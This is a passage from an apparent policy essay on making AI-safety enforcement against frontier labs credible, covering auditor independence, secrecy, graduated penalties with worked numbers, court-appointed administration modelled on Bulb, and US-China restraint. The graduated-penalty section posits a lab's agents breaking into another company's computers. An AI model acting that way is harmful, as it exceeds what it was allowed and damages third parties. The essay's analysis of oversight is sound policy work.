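The regulator changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment rather than from pooled fees or repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, while two teams can honestly disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. The Gujarat reforms would therefore work best for conditions that can be checked as matters of fact, such as whether a lab ran a required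 test before releasing a model.

Bond ratings are more like AI audits because they involve judgment. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Its competitor Moody's had switched in 1970. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before its own switch, and that its ratings then rose to about the same level. The agency's judgment became more generous, though not necessarily because anyone lied.

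Pooled fees would be easy to set up. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and a state or federal agency could collect auditors' fees in the same way. The agency could assign an auditor to each lab for a fixed term, say three years, during which the lab could not dismiss the auditor.

Auditors who take no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. METR took no fee, but it needed OpenAI's permission to come in. Its researchers wrote that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right to enter would remove that worry because labs could not refuse to let auditors in.

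### Too few auditors

Few people can audit a frontier lab, and many of them have worked for one or may want to. Under the accord, six companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December, within four weeks of the meeting that set the date. If only two or three organisations can do the work, random assignment will still stop a lab from choosing the most lenient, but each lab will soon know them all well. Accounting firms could supply more staff, and California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new rules. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but most have little experience of testing what a model can do.

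A shortage of auditors also makes it hard to punish a bad one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after Enron's fraud came to light, leaving only four large accounting firms. Three years later one of them, KPMG, admitted helping clients to evade tax. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if KPMG paid $456 million and met conditions on its conduct, probably in part because they feared leaving only three firms. The government was in the same position as officials who depend on a lab they can't replace.

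Pooled fees would help here too if they were high enough to attract new auditors. A government could also lend its own testers to private teams, but that would make the auditors less independent of the officials who support the labs.

### Secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A report that explains how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers, and one that describes training methods would help competitors, including Chinese ones. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed no more than thirty quotations from its models' reasoning. The Illinois law lets labs redact trade secrets and anything that would harm cyber security, public safety or national security.

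But officials face little political backlash for ignoring a finding that nobody else can read. A verifier could instead publish short answers to fixed questions, such as whether the lab ran the required tests, when it learned of an intrusion and whether it fixed the faults found last time. These answers would seldom reveal anything useful to an attacker. METR also found an easy way to limit the damage from redactions. It kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that OpenAI had not, except where the text noted otherwise.

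Classified work is harder to check this way. Anthropic itself could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and an auditor would need both a security clearance and the Pentagon's consent. The relevant department's inspector general may be the most independent verifier available for this work, although presidents can dismiss inspectors general.

### Blame for a lost lead

A verifier whose report could lead a government to withdraw support from a leading lab would feel some of the pressure that officials feel now. If the lab lost contracts and a Chinese model then overtook its models, newspapers and members of Congress would blame the verifier, who might face no criticism for passing an unsafe lab.

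In 2008, Britain's largest accounting firms faced a similar choice about whether to warn that banks might not survive the next year, knowing that a warning could start a run. The heads of the firms told a House of Lords committee in 2010 that they had discussed the government's support for the banks with ministers before signing the accounts. The firms issued no such warning about any of the big banks. They could defend this, because a bank that the government will rescue will probably survive. But an AI auditor who reasoned the same way might pass a lab because officials were certain to forgive it.

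If a company or person harmed by an AI system could sue an auditor who had negligently passed it, the auditor would also have something to lose from being too lenient. Unlimited liability would deter the few people who can do the work, since even a large auditing firm could not pay for a catastrophe. Liability capped at several years' fees would still discourage leniency.

It would also help if auditors reported only whether a lab had missed a deadline or failed to fix a fault, and left the consequences to the law or to officials. An automatic penalty would partly undo this separation, because everyone knows what will follow from the finding. Auditors would therefore face the most pressure under the rules that leave officials the least discretion. A second team could check a random sample of findings, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so that no single auditor would have to take all the blame.

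### After the report

In a second trial in Gujarat, described by the same four economists in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the regulator inspected a random half of the plants about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants polluted only slightly less. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and the additional inspections mostly found ordinary ones. If labs expect officials to forgive everything short of a disaster, more audits will likewise do little to change their behavior.

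Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022) review auditing in finance, health and environmental protection in *Outsider Oversight*. They argue that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that rules on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after the audit matter a great deal.

The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a model for what happens afterwards. It investigates plane crashes and can legally demand evidence, but it can't order airlines or regulators to change anything. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, he must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if he refuses. The board says most of its recommendations eventually succeed, although some take many years.

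Congress could copy this for AI. A verifier that found a breach would notify every agency that buys from the lab, leases it land or gives it computing time, and each agency would have 30 days to say publicly what it would do. An agency could still say that it needed the lab too much to act, but other labs and the members of Congress who vote on the agency's budget would see that response.

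## Can the cost of withdrawal be lowered enough to make it believable?

Officials can probably limit the damage from penalising one lab at a time enough to make the threat believable. They can keep a second supplier ready, withdraw support in small steps, or impose losses on a lab's owners while its models keep running. Penalising all the leading labs together would still mean losing ground to China unless China slowed down too, and Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of accidents.

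### A second supplier that works

The Pentagon made awards to four labs in 2025, but its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that it was "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A lab with a contract can replace another only once it has security approval, its model runs on the agency's computers and staff have tried it on their real work.

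The Pentagon has since added suppliers, clearing seven firms in May to put their products on classified networks. Newer suppliers said approval now took less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to The Indian Express' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. But most of the seven could not replace Claude. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) names only OpenAI and Google as sources of frontier models, while the others mainly provide chips, cloud computing or communications. One of the seven, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model. At the end of August, the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini, so its users can now switch between models from three labs.

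In June Trump ordered the national-security agencies to change their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order does not cover ordinary civilian work, but in a 2025 memo the White House budget office asked agencies to write contracts that let them move data and models to another vendor. The General Services Administration also runs a site where civilian staff can try models from several labs.

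How quickly an agency can switch depends on how it uses the model. Some civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. The Pentagon, however, had built it into Maven, its main platform for organising intelligence, and took just over seven months, missing its own deadline by more than a month. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, saying such tools are "not just plug and play".

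Accounts also differ on how good the replacements are. Michael says that troops using Maven like the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, but he argued for excluding Anthropic, which gives him a reason to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That gap seems to come mostly from features missing on GenAI.mil, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect the models to their email. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

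Slow switching can undo the benefit of having more suppliers. Suppose that, during the six-month cut in the worked example, other labs can eventually replace 80% of the lab's value. If agencies need three months to move their work and get nothing from the new supplier until then, the country loses 36 units, more than the 25 it gains. If they need one month, it loses 20, and officials would make the cut. An agency could shorten the move by routinely giving a second lab a fifth of the work on each important task. That costs more than using one lab, because staff have to maintain two systems, but the agency would find out whether the replacement worked before it needed it.

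Easy switching has a drawback, because officials can also use it against a lab whose safety limits they dislike. OpenAI's readiness to take over helped the Pentagon drop Anthropic. But a government's dependence on a lab gives the lab little protection, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic when, by Michael's account, the department had no other working model.

### Withdrawing support in steps

Graduated withholding means withdrawing support in steps, from small and reversible to large. Bank regulators work this way, first limiting a weak bank's growth and only later closing it. The Commerce Department did something similar in June when it restricted two of Anthropic's models but not its older ones.

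Trump's June memorandum contains one step of such a ladder. The heads of national-security agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that agencies should adopt reliable and controllable AI, so on paper the rule is closer to a safety condition than anything in the leading bills in Congress. Another is that no company should be able to switch off or alter a system that troops depend on, which recalls the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The override is weak because an agency head, who is also the customer, can grant an exception for up to a year and need only report it to two presidential advisers.

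The memorandum has no smaller penalty for a first offence. A graduated penalty might have four steps, each lasting two months unless the lab repairs its fault sooner. The first three steps would withdraw an eighth, a quarter and half of the support, and the fourth would withdraw all of it. Suppose a lab's agents have broken into another company's computers and the lab has reported it late. The losses below are for a lab that others can hardly replace, in the invented units of the worked example.

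| Step | Who loses what | Lab's loss | Country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new awards or renewals | The lab loses contracts it hoped to win; agencies take their second choice | 4 | 2 |
| No use of the lab's agents on government systems | The lab loses those sales; staff use its chatbot or a competitor's agents | 8 | 4 |
| Existing contracts end | The lab loses its federal sales; agencies and their software contractors pay to switch | 17 | 8 |
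| Federal computing ends too | The lab loses supercomputer time and new sites on federal land; federal scientists lose a tool and developers a tenant | 33 | 16 |

If officials imposed a six-month cut all at once, the country would lose 48 units, more than the gain of 25, so they would give way. On the ladder, the country loses no more than 16 at any step. By the third step, it would lose only 24 more if officials went on to the end, so the lab could not expect them to stop. A lab that works this out will repair the fault early, when the country has lost 2 or 6 units.

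The last step would cost less if the computing power stayed in use. Any lab can use the chips and power lines, so a government lease could require the developer to offer the space to another lab if officials excluded the first. The developer would keep collecting rent, and its lenders would have less reason to object.

The ladder is better at getting faults repaired than at preventing them. A lab that can end the penalty by making the repair risks only the first step. If complying costs 10 and officials detect half of all breaches, a lab that breaks the rule and repairs the fault when caught expects to lose half of 14, or 7, so it does better by breaking the rule. Officials could instead start repeat offenders at the third step. A repeat offender would then expect to lose half of 27, or 13.5, and would comply.

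Each step also gives the lab another chance to lobby. A law could set the dates in advance, so that each step would happen unless officials acted to stop it. Officials would still need the power to skip to stronger measures when a model was dangerous, because a lab that had lost control of a system should not face only refused contracts for the first two months.

### Bulb, an energy supplier

Britain can keep an essential company running while its owners lose it. In November 2021 the energy supplier Bulb ran out of money after gas prices rose sharply. The regulator, Ofgem, usually moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but ministers thought Bulb's 1.5 million customers were too many to move. So Ofgem, with the business secretary's consent, asked the High Court to put Bulb into special administration.

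The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) explains that an ordinary administrator tries to get the best result for creditors and may have no reason to keep a critical service going. Under a 2011 law, a special administrator of an energy supplier must give priority to maintaining supply at the lowest reasonable cost until someone rescues or buys the company.

The court appointed three insolvency specialists, who ran Bulb for 13 months with government money while service stayed at normal levels. The specialists' advisers approached 77 companies and investors, but only one, Octopus Energy, made a final bid. Bulb's shareholders lost everything, as its chief executive, Hayden Wood, told a UK Parliament hearing.

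The government spent about £3 billion and later expected to recover all but £6 million, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse*. This was partly luck, because energy prices fell after official forecasters had put the cost at £6.5 billion in November 2022.

A similar law for AI would let a court appoint someone to run a lab that had broken its conditions. Agencies and other essential users would keep access to its models, and most engineers would keep their jobs, but the owners would lose some or all of their shares. The country would give up little, while the owners could lose far more than any contract is worth. At OpenAI's reported value of $1.25 trillion, 1% of the shares is worth $12.5 billion, more than 60 times its 2025 Pentagon award.

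Bulb was insolvent, but a lab that breaks a safety rule may not be. British water law offers a closer model, because a court can put a water company into special administration for seriously breaching its main duties, even if the company can pay its debts. In America the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so Congress would have to define the loss of shares as a penalty and require a hearing first. If a lab did go bankrupt, Casar's draft House resolution would send it through ordinary bankruptcy, where the court's main concern is the creditors. Adding a duty to keep essential users supplied would make it easier for the government to follow through on a refusal to rescue the owners.

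A harder problem is that the administrator may need the people who deserve the penalty. Wood kept his £250,000 salary during Bulb's administration because, he said, he had been asked to stay and help customers, according to the BBC's *Boss of failed energy firm Bulb defends £250,000 salary*. A lab's engineers are much harder to replace than an energy supplier's managers. Labs also pay many engineers partly in shares, so a penalty on shareholders would give those engineers a reason to leave.

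An administrator could encourage ordinary staff to stay by replacing their shares with new ones or with cash, while keeping senior managers only for a fixed handover period, without bonuses. Some engineers would still leave, but most of them would probably join other American labs, so the country would lose less than the company.

Agencies can also arrange to keep using a lab's model without taking over the lab. Under the June memorandum, contracts must prevent a vendor from disabling or changing an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a penalised lab from retaliating by switching off its model. A contract could also let the agency keep using the installed version for, say, six months after officials exclude the lab. The Pentagon did much the same when it kept using Claude during the war with Iran. But an old version soon falls behind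 its competitors, and somebody has to fix its security flaws.

### Who would hold the weights?

A change of control puts a lab's weights at risk of theft, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bulb's advisers approached 77 possible buyers. If an administrator invited that many to inspect a lab, a foreign intelligence service might well try to be among them or to bribe someone who was. Security staff who expected to lose their jobs might also be careless or resentful.

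The administrator could reduce the risk by leaving the weights where they are, paying the security team to stay and letting bidders test the model without copying it. The June memorandum also directs agencies to offer willing companies help with threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre protection. Officials should continue that help throughout the takeover.

Putting a frontier lab under public control also creates a danger that didn't arise with the energy supplier Bulb, because a government can use a frontier model to watch its citizens. If the Pentagon could have asked for an administrator in February 2026, the administrator might have allowed the surveillance and weapons uses that Anthropic had refused. Officials who could request an administrator might also look for a safety breach in order to get control.

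Appointment by a court gives administrators some protection from political control. Bulb's administrators answered to the court, not to ministers, but the government funded the administration and used that position to tell them how to buy energy. It instructed them to buy mostly at each day's price, against Ofgem's advice to fix at least some prices in advance. Prices fell, so the decision saved about £240 million, but it shows how much control a funder can have over an independent administrator.

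A law for AI labs would therefore need to limit the administrator as well as the ministers. It could forbid any use of the models that the lab's terms prohibited before the takeover, bar the government from holding the weights, and end the administrator's appointment after a year unless the court renewed it. The lab's revenue could fund the administrator's work, which would give ministers less leverage. These limits might still fail in a war, when judges tend to defer to the government, so there is good reason to reserve administration for the worst breaches and fine labs in shares for the rest.

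### Restraint on both sides

All these designs take China's behaviour as given. If Chinese labs slowed down at the same time, America would lose less of its lead by penalising its own. In the worked example, cutting off three labs for six months costs 180 units and gains 55. Chinese labs would have to match about 70% of the American slowdown to bring the cost down to the gain. For a two-month cut, which costs 60 units, they would have to match only about 8%.

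In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were setting up the channel so that either side could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

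Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a summit in the city that week, Trump said that America opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. Neither government has publicly promised to slow a lab, delay a release or penalise a developer, so the talks have not yet made restraint easier for either side.

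To change that, American officials would need a way to check what China did. Releases are the easiest to check, because anyone can see when a new model appears, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, already tests Chinese models. But a lab can hold back a release and keep training. Pre-release tests would be harder to check. If both countries used the same tests, each could ask to see the other's results, and outsiders could repeat the tests on any model that its developer later published.

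Training is the most important activity to check and the easiest to hide. Satellites can find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Chinese labs also rent chips in other countries. An agreement on training would need records from the data centres' operators and probably visits by inspectors, whom both governments would suspect of spying.

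The history of arms control suggests that the present talks are far from producing limits each side can verify. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline to prevent misunderstandings, but it limited no weapons. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. The new incident channel resembles the hotline. It could still help a little, because officials who learned that Chinese labs had suffered similar accidents would find it harder to argue that caution put only America at a disadvantage.

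Beijing's motives are another difficulty, because a country that is behind gains from any pause that binds the leader more tightly. Trump has already accused China of wanting to hold America back. So an agreement would have to cover conduct that both governments fear, such as agents that break into other countries' systems. Each government could promise to suspend any developer whose agents did this until the developer had fixed the fault. This promise would be easier to check than a general slowdown, because the victim would often find out about a breach.

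Washington can also lose less by showing restraint, without China's agreement, if it limits sales of advanced chips to China. With less computing power, Chinese labs can gain less while an American lab is suspended. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that these limits would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### If every leading lab is in breach

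A second supplier is little use if it has broken the same rule as the first. British officials faced a similar problem with energy. They believed they could not move customers to a competitor in the usual way if one large supplier or two medium-sized ones together collapsed, because the market could not absorb more than a million households at once. If all the leading labs broke the rule, the only replacement left would be a model the government runs itself. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Nvidia offers the Pentagon open models that staff can inspect and modify. These could probably handle routine work such as summaries and translation, but the open models closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese.

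The lower steps of the ladder still work. With three labs in breach and none able to replace another, the country would lose 52.5 units in total from the first three steps, just under the gain of 55. It would lose 60 from the fourth, so officials would stop before it. The labs could foresee this, but a lab that held out through the first three steps would still lose 29 units, nearly three times what it would lose by complying.

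Administration would work badly. Few people could run one frontier lab, let alone four, and a government that controlled all of them would have the power that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Bulb attracted only one final bidder when it failed alone, and labs that were being penalized themselves could hardly buy one another. Fines paid in shares would work better. They would not shut down any models, and if every lab paid in proportion to its breach, none would fall behind another. Their main drawback is that investors may put less money into American AI.

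Officials could also cut off the three labs in turn, for two months each. The other two would still be working and could replace a fifth of the missing value, so the last step would cost 48 instead of 60, which is less than the gain. But agencies would have to move work to a lab that was itself waiting for a penalty, and the last lab in line would have four months to lobby for a reprieve. Officials would therefore have to publish the order and dates before the first cut, and might start with the lab whose breach did the most harm.
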